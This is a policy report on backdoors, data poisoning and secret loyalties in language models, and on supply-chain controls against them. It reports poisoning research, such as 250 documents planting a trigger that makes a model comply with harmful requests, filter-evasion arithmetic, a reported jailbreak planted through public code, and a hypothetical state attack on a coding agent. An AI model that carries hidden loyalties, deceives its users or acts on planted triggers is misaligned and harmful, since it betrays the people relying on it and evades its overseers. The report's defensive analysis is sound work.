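| Sabotage | Performs worse or costs more to run | Fairly easy with ordinary performance tests | Untargeted (availability) attack |
| Ideological bias | Slants its answers consistently | Fairly easy by asking many political questions | Targeted (integrity) attack |
| Basic backdoor | Misbehaves when a trigger appears | Harder, since it can stay dormant during tests | Backdoor |
| Secret loyalty | Works for the attacker in many situations, without a fixed trigger | Hardest | None |

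Banerjee and Aarne consider bias the least worrying kind of subversion and secret loyalties the most serious in the long run. They think a basic backdoor and a secret loyalty may begin with the same tampering, with the result depending on how capable the model is. A weak model learns a fixed response to a signal, while a much more capable one might plan on the attacker's behalf and hide what it was doing. They think current models cannot do this. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, a paper from May 2026, describes the first experimental models with a limited form of secret loyalty.

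Hershkovitz's INSS primer has no category for secret loyalties, but it covers tampering with sources an AI system looks up while running, such as Wikipedia, as well as with training data. Banerjee and Aarne focus on the model itself. The choice of definition affects how much evidence there is, because most of what researchers have seen hostile states do falls under Hershkovitz's wider one.

### Cost and feasibility

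Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a model's training data, which would make larger datasets harder to poison. One earlier experiment used 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be roughly 155,000 documents of about 1,700 tokens each.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and trained 72 models in all, including repeats and variations. A hundred documents were too few, but with 250 the backdoor worked at every size,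 even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

The backdoor made the models produce gibberish when the input contained a trigger phrase. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without first turning the models into chatbots. They measured perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The trigger raised it by more than 200. The backdoor did not make the models write insecure code, give away secrets or favour anyone. Anthropic describes the experiments as using "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

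Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments with other behaviours. In one, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that shapes how a model behaves as an assistant. The trigger made a model with 8 billion weights comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. This backdoor would be more useful to an attacker than one that produces gibberish, but most fine-tuning data are private, so the attacker would probably need someone inside the company or one of its contractors.

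An outsider who posts poisoned text on the web has much less control. Developers may filter the text out or never collect it, which is why Banerjee and Aarne call this attack "spray and pray". Later training may also weaken the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the German backdoor slowly became less reliable. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. Anthropic's 2024 experiments showed that backdoors can survive safety training, but those backdoors were not planted during pretraining, the first and largest stage.

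Banerjee and Aarne reply that filters would have to be extraordinarily accurate. If 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor and a filter catches a share r of them, the attacker has to publish 250/(1 − r) documents. That is 25,000 if the filter catches 99% and 250,000 if it catches 99.9%. They estimate that a model with 5 trillion weights would have a training dataset of 100 trillion tokens. Even 250,000 documents would be only about 0.0003% of that text.

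This calculation is too favourable to the attacker. It assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model nearly 400 times larger than any Souly and colleagues tested. It also assumes that each document's chance of getting past the filter is independent of the others, but a developer whose filter had caught 249,750 suspicious documents would presumably notice what they had in common and look for the rest. An attacker could disguise the documents. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to identify the poisoned examples even when given an exact description of the attack. But that attack used fine-tuning data, so it would mainly help an insider.

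The closest case to a successful attack from outside dates from 2025. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from it, and users could then get past the model's safeguards. If the account is right, one person did this with no special access. However, their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote, and confirming that the text caused the behaviour would require DeepSeek's training records.

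Hershkovitz argues that poisoning often has a lower barrier to entry than conventional cyber operations, since the attacker may not have to break into anything. The argument is convincing on cost, because any state can afford to publish a few hundred documents, or a few hundred thousand. It is less clear that an outsider can make a leading commercial model learn a specific behaviour useful to the attacker and keep it through the rest of training, though a developer or well-placed employee could do this far more easily.

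### Whether tests would find it

The premise about testing has stronger support. TrojAI's detectors performed poorly on realistic language-model backdoors, and the cryptographic proofs rule out a test that catches every backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne add that a backdoor can require several signals at once. The developer's own tests might include one of these signals and still not trigger the backdoor.

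Souly and colleagues point out that defenders have an advantage because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text first. The defender can then inspect both the dataset and the finished model with methods the attacker didn't know about. Banerjee and Aarne are similarly relaxed about crude tampering with weights, because developers can compare copies of the model saved throughout training. However, these advantages belong to the developer. A ministry that downloads an open-weight model usually has neither the training data nor the saved copies, and it can't simply ask for them if it distrusts the developer.

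The premise also makes the argument hard to refute, since tests that find no backdoor prove little. But evidence could come from other sources, such as a defector, a prosecution or a leak of internal documents, and a state programme that ran for years would have many chances to produce some. It is fair to give the argument less weight the longer no such evidence appears.

### Motive and access

Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely attackers. They point to Stuxnet, the malware used against a nuclear programme, and Triton, which targeted industrial control systems. These cases show that states will sabotage technology they consider important. It is not clear that AI models are important enough, and Banerjee and Aarne think attacks that merely degrade a model are unlikely for now. They expect such attacks to become more likely as AI becomes central to weapons, or if the United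 States and China enter an AI arms race.

An insider may have legitimate access to the training data, the code or the weights, and a foreign intelligence service can recruit one. Insiders know where the monitoring is weak, but they risk prosecution. Banerjee and Aarne rate them as moderately likely attackers and are particularly worried about executives, because a senior leader can often override security controls and give a business reason for unusual access. A chief executive might want a model to be secretly loyal to him or her, with no foreign state involved. Engineers who train the models have less authority but can do their work without attracting much attention.

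The best-known attempt by outsiders to influence AI models through their training data is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites unrelated to the newspaper. It had about 150 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. At that rate, it could publish the 250,000 documents in Banerjee and Aarne's calculation in less than a month. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) explained that the sites only repost material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

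The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, found the sites so awkward for people to use that it suspected they were meant for machines. It called the tactic "LLM grooming" (an LLM is a large language model). The researchers described this only as a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

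The network seems to have little effect on chatbots for its size. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false. In the study's own test of four chatbots with 13 prompts, 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually without endorsing the claim. Nearly all these citations came in answers to very specific questions that reputable sources had not covered. The study concluded that these gaps, known as data voids, explained the results better than deliberate grooming did.

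*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a much larger study for a NATO research centre, supports the doubts about Pravda but not the explanation. It examined 18,263 answers from AI assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 4.0% for answers in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions. These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so a shortage of other information can't have been the main reason. The study attributed the citations to the way the assistants choose sources, and found no increase in them before the election that would suggest a coordinated campaign.

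Other studies give very different numbers, partly because they measure different things. In the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), two models repeated contested or false pro-Kremlin claims in about seven out of ten answers, but the researchers had chosen topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the German broadcaster NDR counted more than 800,000 German-language Pravda articles over three years, yet chatbots cited the network in only two of NDR's 30 queries. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that there are 500,000 or more Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month across the European Union. That figure is the product of several rough estimates, so an error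 in any of them would change it proportionally.

Hardly any of this concerns backdoors. When a chatbot searches the web and cites a bad page, its weights have not changed, and blocking the site solves the problem. A false claim learned in training would be harder to remove, but it would still lack the trigger that a backdoor needs. The network does show that a pro-Russian group can put enormous amounts of text where AI developers may collect it.

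Better evidence of intent comes from 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under US, UK and EU sanctions for supporting Kremlin-directed disinformation. *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes plans for Wikipedia-style sites that would influence search engines and chatbots. According to one planning document for Germany, the project had created 200,000 web pages and aimed to use edited articles to "train" six AI platforms a month. Bloomberg, which published the story, used old internet address records to confirm that 42 of the sites had existed, according to a Ukrainian version on the news site Головне в Україні. Contractors like this have a reason to exaggerate to justify their budgets. But the plans show that people working for the Russian state want to change the answers AI models give their users, and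 planting a hidden trigger would be a further technical step.

A developer under state direction could plant a backdoor in its own model without having to break in anywhere or get past anyone's filters. This is the main fear about Chinese models, and the public evidence for it is indirect. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of copying the abilities of American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The agencies wrote that the companies had taken billions of tokens of output since late 2024 while hiding where their requests came from, and that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. PC Gamer reported that China's embassy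 had dismissed a similar, earlier accusation from the White House as "pure slander".

If the agencies are right, their claims show at most that these companies will deceive American suppliers on a large scale and that Beijing knows and does not stop them. They do not show that Beijing directs the copying or that the companies have planted backdoors in models.

The advisory also recommends that American providers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the copied data are less useful. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists some of the methods. A provider can limit how much reasoning the model shows, vary how it gives correct information, make its style inconsistent, or switch the suspect to a weaker model without saying so. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators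 when they change a model's behaviour, presumably so that nobody mistakes the altered answers for the model's real ones.

This is data poisoning, and in Banerjee and Aarne's terms a mild form of sabotage. It plants no trigger, and the agencies say the companies receiving the altered data are taking it in breach of the terms of use. But three US security agencies have publicly recommended secretly altering what a rival's models learn. That makes it hard to argue that no respectable government would consider doing so, and a Chinese official could cite their document to justify something similar.

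No confirmed case of a state planting a backdoor in a deployed model is public, which is the main objection to the premise about motive and access. Hershkovitz writes that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but also that attacks on the training of deployed language models remain "largely theoretical". The cases in the primer fit the second statement better, because none of them involved a state planting a hidden trigger in a model. They are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users taught to misbehave in 2016; the manipulation of Wikipedia and an image dataset in 2023; the Pravda network; and research on a model that recommended doses of the drug warfarin. DeepSeek R1 may contain a real backdoor, but it would be the work of Pliny, not of a state.

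Ordinary hacking may also be a better use of a state's resources. An intelligence service that breaks into a network can choose its target, see whether the attack has worked and take what it wants the same day. If it poisons training data instead, it may wait a year to find out whether the developer used the data. Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals off their list of likely attackers because ransomware and data theft are simpler and pay better, though Hershkovitz includes criminals. States care less about profit, but they too have limited budgets and face retaliation if somebody traces an attack to them. However, a single backdoored model might reach far more targets than a single break-in.

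### How much damage a backdoor could do

Banerjee and Aarne illustrate this with a scenario set in late 2028, when AI agents write about 95% of new code at leading US technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers have spent years finding flaws in one program after another, and defenders keep fixing them. They see that a few coding agents now write most American software, so altering one agent could put flaws into thousands of systems at once.

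In one hypothetical attack, Chinese intelligence steals the passwords of engineers at an AI company and learns how the company filters its training data. It then floods public code repositories with examples that the filter will miss. The company's next coding agent introduces subtle security flaws, but only when it recognises an American software project, and rarely enough that the flaws look like normal mistakes. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies install the code, and Chinese intelligence uses the flaws to get into financial, military and industrial systems. The company discovers the backdoor nine months later. By then, nobody can tell which code is safe, and the United States has to rewrite much of it.

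The reasoning about scale is sound, because compromising one supplier is efficient when many organisations depend on a few. The attackers in the scenario also steal the details of the filter, which deals with the uncertainty of poisoning from outside. But they steal them by phishing and still have to break into the systems one by one at the end, so the backdoor makes ordinary hacking more productive rather than replacing it. Attackers who already had lasting access to the company's internal systems might also find quicker ways to use that access.

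The scenario also requires flaws that are rare enough to look normal but common enough to expose much of the economy to attack. Both could be true if attackers know what kinds of mistake to look for and defenders don't, because a modest number of flaws would then be enough. That number might still be too small for a simultaneous attack on banks, the armed forces and industry.

Other examples are smaller in scale. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a drone that works normally until it sees a particular marking and then fails to attack, or an intelligence system that regularly underestimates an enemy. Hershkovitz stresses that an attacker could plant a backdoor years ahead and leave it dormant until a crisis. The mere possibility would leave commanders unsure which systems to trust when they needed them, even if most were clean.

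Adoption figures show that the opportunity for attackers is growing, but they don't measure the consequences of an attack. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. They also report that the potential value of the US Department of Defense's AI contracts rose from $269 million in August 2022 to $4.3 billion a year later. Yet a backdoor in a model that an official uses every day to draft emails might achieve very little. The consequences depend on how much a model can do before a person or another program checks its work.

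Human review is the best reason to doubt that a backdoor would cause a disaster. Programmers review code, analysts compare sources, and a weapon may need a person's approval to fire. These checks work well against obvious errors, but less well against a plausible assessment that is slightly too optimistic or the kind of security flaw that experienced programmers also miss. AI agents are also attractive mainly because they do more work than people have time to check.

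### Why not leave it to the suppliers

Someone could accept all of this and still think that preventing backdoors is the suppliers' job. Discovery would ruin a company that sold backdoored models, so suppliers have a strong reason to prevent tampering. A developer under pressure from its government to add a backdoor would also know that one proven case could end its business abroad. The government would risk losing one of its most valuable exporters for a backdoor it might be able to use only once.

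This is a serious deterrent to a careless or widespread backdoor. How well it works depends on the chance of being caught, which may be low if the premise about testing is right. Proving that a backdoor was deliberate is even harder than finding it, because a planted security flaw in AI-written code looks like any other flaw, and a developer confronted with a suspicious pattern can blame bad training data, perhaps truthfully. Even a state that valued its AI exports might plant a narrow backdoor and save it for a war, when lost sales would matter little to it.

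When the supplier is the victim, the prospect of discovery can encourage an attack instead of deterring it. In the coding-agent scenario, the compromised company is American, and Chinese AI and software firms win customers from their American competitors after the discovery. Discovery therefore partly benefits the attacker, as long as nobody can prove who was responsible.

Suppliers also don't suffer most of the harm from a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne compare tampering with service failures, which AI companies work hard to prevent because every hour offline loses them revenue and annoys customers. A dormant backdoor does the company no harm until someone uses it, and then much of the damage falls on banks, hospitals or soldiers who had no say in how the company protected its training data. The company has some reason to guard against that, but less than the country has. The company also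 can't do some of the work, such as watching foreign intelligence services or investigating whether one has recruited an employee.

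## Treating a model as a software component

Since suppliers bear little of the harm a backdoor can do, government cyber agencies advise organisations to check the models they buy or download. The agencies mostly treat a model as another component from an outside supplier, and extend the controls organisations already have for such components to weights and training data. NIST explains in its taxonomy of attacks that AI is software, so it has the usual weaknesses of the software supply chain, plus new dependencies such as datasets and other people's models.

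The main guidance on data is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) wrote with CISA (the US civilian cyber security agency), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In October, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published broader guidance that also covers models, software, hardware and outside services. It reissued this guidance in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The new version added advice on quarantining outside data and testing how models perform, according to the list of changes in the Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026).

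Suppose a ministry downloads an open-weight language model to read bids for government contracts and rate each bidder as low, medium or high risk. In the first case, the model is sound, but its file also contains a program that gives an attacker remote control of any computer that loads it. In the second case, the file contains only weights, but they have a backdoor that makes the model give a low risk rating to any bid that mentions a certain subsidiary.

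### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the hash, and with a modern method nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. The developer publishes the hash, and the ministry calculates the hash of its own copy and compares the two. However, an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash next to it. A digital signature helps because it also shows who published the file. The NSA and its partners want the original version of a dataset to be signed, and anyone who revises the data to sign the revision. They also recommend a log of changes that people can add to but not rewrite.

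These checks work equally well in both of the ministry's cases if the attacker altered the file after the developer published it. They would also work against the weight-editing method Microsoft demonstrated if the ministry had recorded the correct hash beforehand and checked it each time it loaded the model.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre acknowledges that a hash or signature "only verifies integrity against the source" and does not cover modifications made before publication. It makes this point about data and refers readers back to it for models. If a developer plants a backdoor or unknowingly trains on poisoned data, the developer will sign the backdoored weights as genuine, and the ministry's hash will match.

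The NSA and its partners describe an attack on image datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses. If a site's owner lets its domain expire, somebody else can buy it and replace the picture, so people who download the dataset later get an image the curator never saw. The agencies say an attacker could often buy enough domains to poison a dataset for about $1,000, and in one case for as little as $60. The curator can prevent this by recording a hash of each picture when adding it to the list.

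Hashes don't help with the other attack, on Wikipedia. Wikipedia releases a copy of its text twice a month at known times, and an attacker can edit pages just before the release, so that volunteers have no time to undo the damage. The copy's hash would still be valid, because the false text was already in the copy when it was released. The agencies cite an estimate that up to 6.5% of Wikipedia is vulnerable to this attack. They suggest that Wikipedia copy its pages in a random order, or freeze edits until somebody has reviewed them.

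Ordinary web pages have no original version to hash. The NSA and its partners propose that developers trust an item, such as a picture and its caption, only if it appears on many different websites. That would stop an attacker who controls only one site, but it might not stop something like the Pravda network unless the developer recognised its many sites as a single source.

### Safe file formats

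The first of the ministry's cases, a program hidden in a model file, has happened many times. Developers often save models in a format called pickle, which can store instructions as well as numbers, and a computer may run those instructions when it loads the file. *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (Goodin, 2024) reports that the security firm JFrog found roughly 100 uploads to Hugging Face, a large public model repository, that performed hidden and unwanted actions. The "backdoor" in that title is the older kind, a program that lets an intruder into a computer. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* covers two malicious models found later, at least one of which connected to an attacker's server.

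Scanners have not solved the problem. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a file that posed as a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. People had downloaded it 108 times in three days, and every scanner on the site had either found nothing wrong or not yet finished. The file contained no real weights and, at 10.2 kilobytes, was clearly too small to be a language model. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) documents a case from May 2026 in which Hugging Face had marked the files as unsafe but people could still download them. By then there were hundreds of malicious entries on Hugging Face and ClawHub, a repository of add-on skills for AI agents, according to The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026).

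A safe file format is a better defence because it cannot store instructions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends formats that hold only weights, or loading software that ignores everything else, and says these rarely have significant drawbacks. A ministry that required them would block the first attack without having to detect it. They would not stop the second attack, because a backdoor consists of ordinary weights and any format that can store the model can also store the backdoor.

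Attackers can also hide malware in a model's weights. A large model has so many weights that small changes to them can encode a program without noticeably affecting its performance. This differs from a backdoor because the hidden program does nothing until other software extracts and runs it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests pruning, compressing or fine-tuning the model, which can scramble the hidden program but often reduces the model's performance somewhat.

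### Quarantine and testing

The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to keep outside data on isolated machines and scan it before moving it to internal systems. The ministry could sensibly do the same with the model. If it loads the file on a machine with no network connection, the hidden program can't reach the attacker, and its attempt may show up in the logs. But the backdoored model will behave normally in quarantine unless somebody gives it a bid that mentions the subsidiary.

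The ministry then tests the model on old bids whose risks it already knows. This comes too late to prevent the first attack, because the program runs as soon as the model loads. The ministry might notice the backdoor's odd ratings if some of the old bids mention the subsidiary and were risky. An attacker could avoid this by using a company that didn't exist when those bids came in.

The ministry also has to test the exact version it will use. Many organisations compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, so it can run on cheaper hardware. NIST cites research in which a language model seemed harmless at full precision but became harmful after compression. Such a model would pass tests run on the original file, and that file's hash would be correct.

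If the ministry adapts the model with outside data, it needs to check those data for malware and for poisoned examples, which are much harder to detect. The NSA and its partners recommend looking for statistical outliers and removing suspicious examples, but they call filtering at the scale of the web "a best-effort endeavor" and say it is impractical to prescribe exact methods. They also suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples if there are only a few. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that extra clean text gives little protection, which undermines that advice.

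The Australian Cyber Security Centre also recommends security tools but warns that their effectiveness can be hard to verify. Its examples include scanners for malicious content and for malware hidden in weights. It does not mention detectors like those TrojAI produced to find hidden triggers.

### Trusted sources

Both sets of agencies advise organisations to get data and models from reputable suppliers. This is cheap and would protect the ministry from impostors, whether they had added a malicious program or a backdoor. The fake Qwen model, for instance, was not on Alibaba's own account. But the ministry would still be exposed to a reputable developer whose model had been poisoned without its knowledge, or one that was acting on its government's orders. Some governments ban certain suppliers outright rather than let individual ministries judge which to trust.

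The NSA and its partners go further and say buyers should strongly consider asking for a formal certificate that a model or dataset is free from known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a developer that had missed 250 poisoned documents could sign it honestly, and a dishonest developer could lie. The certificate would be more useful after an attack, when a buyer could use it to claim damages. A ministry that downloads a free model generally has no contract with the developer on which to base such a claim.

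### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program. It is mainly useful when somebody discovers a flaw in a component, because every organisation that has the list can quickly check whether it is affected. In July 2026, CISA and 17 partner agencies published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which sets out what such a list should contain. The document applies to AI software but adds no fields specific to AI. It also allows suppliers to leave out files that are not code, and a supplier could argue that this includes a model's weights.

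The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) had addressed AI separately in May. Its bill of materials for AI has seven groups of entries, covering the list itself, the system as a whole, the models, the datasets, the infrastructure, security measures and performance. For each model, the supplier should give the producer, version, hash, training methods and lineage (any earlier model it came from). For each dataset, the supplier should say who created it, where the data came from, and how they were collected, cleaned and labelled. The group considered a separate entry for how much a system can do without human approval, but decided against it. Such an entry would help a ministry judge how much damage a backdoor could do.

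In the ministry's first case, the bill of materials supplies a hash to check but is otherwise of little use. In the second, the lineage entry could be valuable, because if researchers found a backdoor in a widely used model, the ministry could see at once whether its own model was descended from it. But someone would have to find the backdoor first. The ministry could not do so by reading the list, because an entry such as "text collected from the public web" would not show that 250 of the documents are poisoned.

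The ministry would also have to take the supplier's word for what is on the list. A signature shows who wrote a bill of materials, but CISA's minimum elements don't cover whether it is accurate and complete. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says a bill of materials is not sufficient and has to be connected to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories. These tools work well for ordinary software because researchers report thousands of flaws in it, but public reports of backdoors in deployed models are so rare that the ministry would have almost nothing to match the list against.

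### Reproducible builds and ensembles

With a reproducible build, a developer publishes a program's source code and build instructions, so anyone can build it and check that the result has the same hash as the released version. For a model, the equivalent inputs are the training data, the code, the settings and the random numbers used in training. If the ministry could repeat the training, it would discover any program added to the file afterwards and any direct edit to the weights. It would not discover poisoned training data, because the same data would produce the same backdoor.

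In practice the ministry can't do this with a large language model. Few developers publish all their training data, and repeating the training could cost as much as the first run. NIST adds that the randomness in machine learning makes such checks harder than for other software. The Australian Cyber Security Centre expects bills of materials for AI to help in future, but for now reproducible builds are realistic mainly for small models.

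An ensemble is a group of models that do the same task so that users can compare their answers. The ministry might give each bid to three models from different developers and have an official read every bid on which they disagree. This could expose the backdoor without anyone knowing the trigger, which none of the other controls can reliably do, but it would not stop a malicious program. If the ministry received 2,000 bids a year and the models disagreed on 5% of them for innocent reasons, officials would have about 100 extra bids to read, a modest amount of work to protect large contracts.

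The method is weaker if the models share the backdoor. Two of them might descend from the same open-weight model, or all three developers might have collected the same poisoned web pages. Comparison is also harder when the output is long. Three models asked to write a program will produce three different programs, and the differences are weak evidence of tampering. The Australian Cyber Security Centre accepts that ensembles may not be practical where the risk is low.

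One version of this idea, which NIST lists among its "certified defenses", gives a mathematical guarantee. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a vote. Each poisoned example is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose there are 50 models, and 40 call a sign a stop sign while 10 call it a speed limit sign. Every vote that moves from "stop" to "speed limit" cuts the lead of 30 by two, so an attacker needs at least 15 poisoned examples to produce a tie. But each model learns from only a fiftieth of the data, which would make a language model much worse. The guarantee also would not cover an attack with 250 documents.

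### Monitoring

Once the model is in use, the agencies recommend that its operators monitor its inputs and outputs. Ordinary network monitoring has a good chance of catching the malicious program, because a ministry's server should not be contacting an unknown computer abroad. The backdoored model is harder to catch because it only rates a few bids a year "low risk", which is one of its normal answers. The NSA and its partners suggest that a slow decline in performance probably means the world has changed since the model was trained, while a sudden, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack, but a rarely used backdoor causes neither. Records of the inputs and outputs would still be useful later, since investigators who learned the trigger could use them to find every bid it had affected.

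NIST also suggests treating the model as an untrusted part of the system and limiting what its output can do. If an official has to check every low rating before the ministry awards a large contract, the backdoor achieves less. Strict limits on what the server can reach would also reduce the harm from the malicious program.

| Control | Malicious program in the file | Backdoor in the weights |
|---|---|---|
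| Hash or signature | Catches it if added after publication | Catches it if added after publication |
| Safe file format | Stops it | No effect |
| Quarantine | Contains it and may reveal it | No effect unless the trigger appears |
| Performance tests | Too late; the program has already run | Catch it only if the test bids include the trigger |
| Trusted source | Excludes impostors | Excludes impostors, but not a poisoned or dishonest developer |
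| Bill of materials | Supplies a hash to check | Identifies related models after somebody finds the backdoor |
| Reproducible build | Catches it if added after training | Catches edited weights but not poisoned data |
| Ensemble | No effect | May reveal it if the other models don't share it |
| Monitoring | Likely to catch its network traffic | Unlikely to catch rare, plausible answers |

### What is voluntary and what is binding

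Nearly all of this is advice. NIST says its taxonomy is voluntary and creates no legal standard. The taxonomy is useful because it gives each type of attack a code, so buyers, suppliers and testers can be sure they mean the same thing. The Australian Cyber Security Centre uses these codes and classifies both of the ministry's cases as supply chain attacks. NIST, however, regards them as different problems. It says that scanning model files can help with some supply chain risks but that detecting poisoned models requires new approaches.

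The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group describes its entries for AI as "not mandatory", and CISA says its own list creates no new requirements. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, goes further for software in general by requiring manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a bill of materials in their technical documentation. Germany's cyber security agency, BSI (2024), explained that manufacturers need not publish the list but must give it to the authorities on request. The duty does not apply until late 2027. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), also points to parallel obligations in the EU's AI Act.

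The US Congress wrote the software-component approach into the annual defence policy act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1512 requires the Department of War to adopt a security policy for all the AI it uses, covering risks such as data poisoning. The policy must extend or add to existing cyber security frameworks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The department had 180 days, as GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* notes, so the deadline fell in mid-June 2026.

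Section 1513 calls for a security framework for the AI that the department buys, covering data poisoning and tampering. According to LexBlog, the department must then write the framework into its procurement rules and its certification scheme for contractors. Contractors will not have to comply until it does. For fiscal year 2027, the House Armed Services Committee has proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department, which could begin to supply the records of known problems that bills of materials need.

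## How a backdoored model differs from backdoored software

Advice that treats a model as a software component assumes that an incident with a model would go much like one with software. The best-documented software case is XZ Utils, a free file-compression package that comes with most versions of Linux. In February and March 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan released two versions with a backdoor that would have let the attacker run any command on certain Linux servers without logging in.

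Tan spent more than two years preparing, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), which the Google programmer Russ Cox compiled. In October 2021 Tan began sending harmless improvements to Lasse Collin, the volunteer who ran the project. The following year, people whose names and addresses appear nowhere else on the internet complained to Collin about slow progress and pressed for a new maintainer. Collin, who had described XZ as an unpaid hobby project, let Tan change the code directly.

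Backdoored software, like a backdoored model, can pass tests and misbehave later. The XZ backdoor stayed dormant until the attacker triggered it with a hidden command at the start of an SSH session (SSH is the standard way to log in to a remote server). It also did nothing if it found some of the tools that programmers use to study running software.

The XZ backdoor did little harm because a programmer caught it early. The SolarWinds attack of 2020 shows the possible scale. Hackers put a backdoor into updates for network-management software from SolarWinds, an American company. The updates carried the company's genuine digital signature, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The hackers then broke into about nine US federal agencies and 100 companies, and nobody noticed for roughly nine months.

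### Discovery

Freund, the programmer who found the XZ backdoor, was looking into slow logins. His report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), describes SSH logins that used too much processor time and errors from a memory-checking tool. A failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoored version installed, instead of 0.3. Freund, who is not a security researcher, first assumed that the fault was only in the copy distributed by Debian, one of the main versions of Linux. He traced it to XZ itself on 28 March 2024, less than five weeks after the first backdoored release.

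Logins were slow because the backdoor did extra work, searching the computer's memory for functions to replace. A backdoor in a model's weights adds no work. The computer does the same number of multiplications whatever the weights are, so a backdoored model produces each word as quickly as a clean one, and it doesn't crash.

Someone would have to detect a model's backdoor from its behaviour. If an AI agent downloaded and ran an attacker's program, as in Microsoft's Lazarus demonstration, network logs might reveal the attack, as they would for software. But if a coding model wrote slightly less secure code for one customer, the customer would see only what looked like ordinary mistakes.

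Software's advantage over models was narrow in the XZ Utils case. Red Hat's versions of Linux had been producing memory errors since 4 March, and Tan had responded with a misleading fix. Debian had already accepted both backdoored releases by the time a programmer investigated a half-second delay and found the backdoor.

### Inspection

Once Freund knew where to look, he could read what the attacker had done. The downloaded release contained a line missing from the project's public source code. That line started a scrambled script, which extracted the backdoor from two files labelled as test data. Freund then recorded the program running with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for where the recordings diverged. The backdoor had redirected a function that SSH uses to check login keys. He had not worked out exactly how this would let the attacker in, but he published enough for others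 to confirm the finding and continue the analysis.

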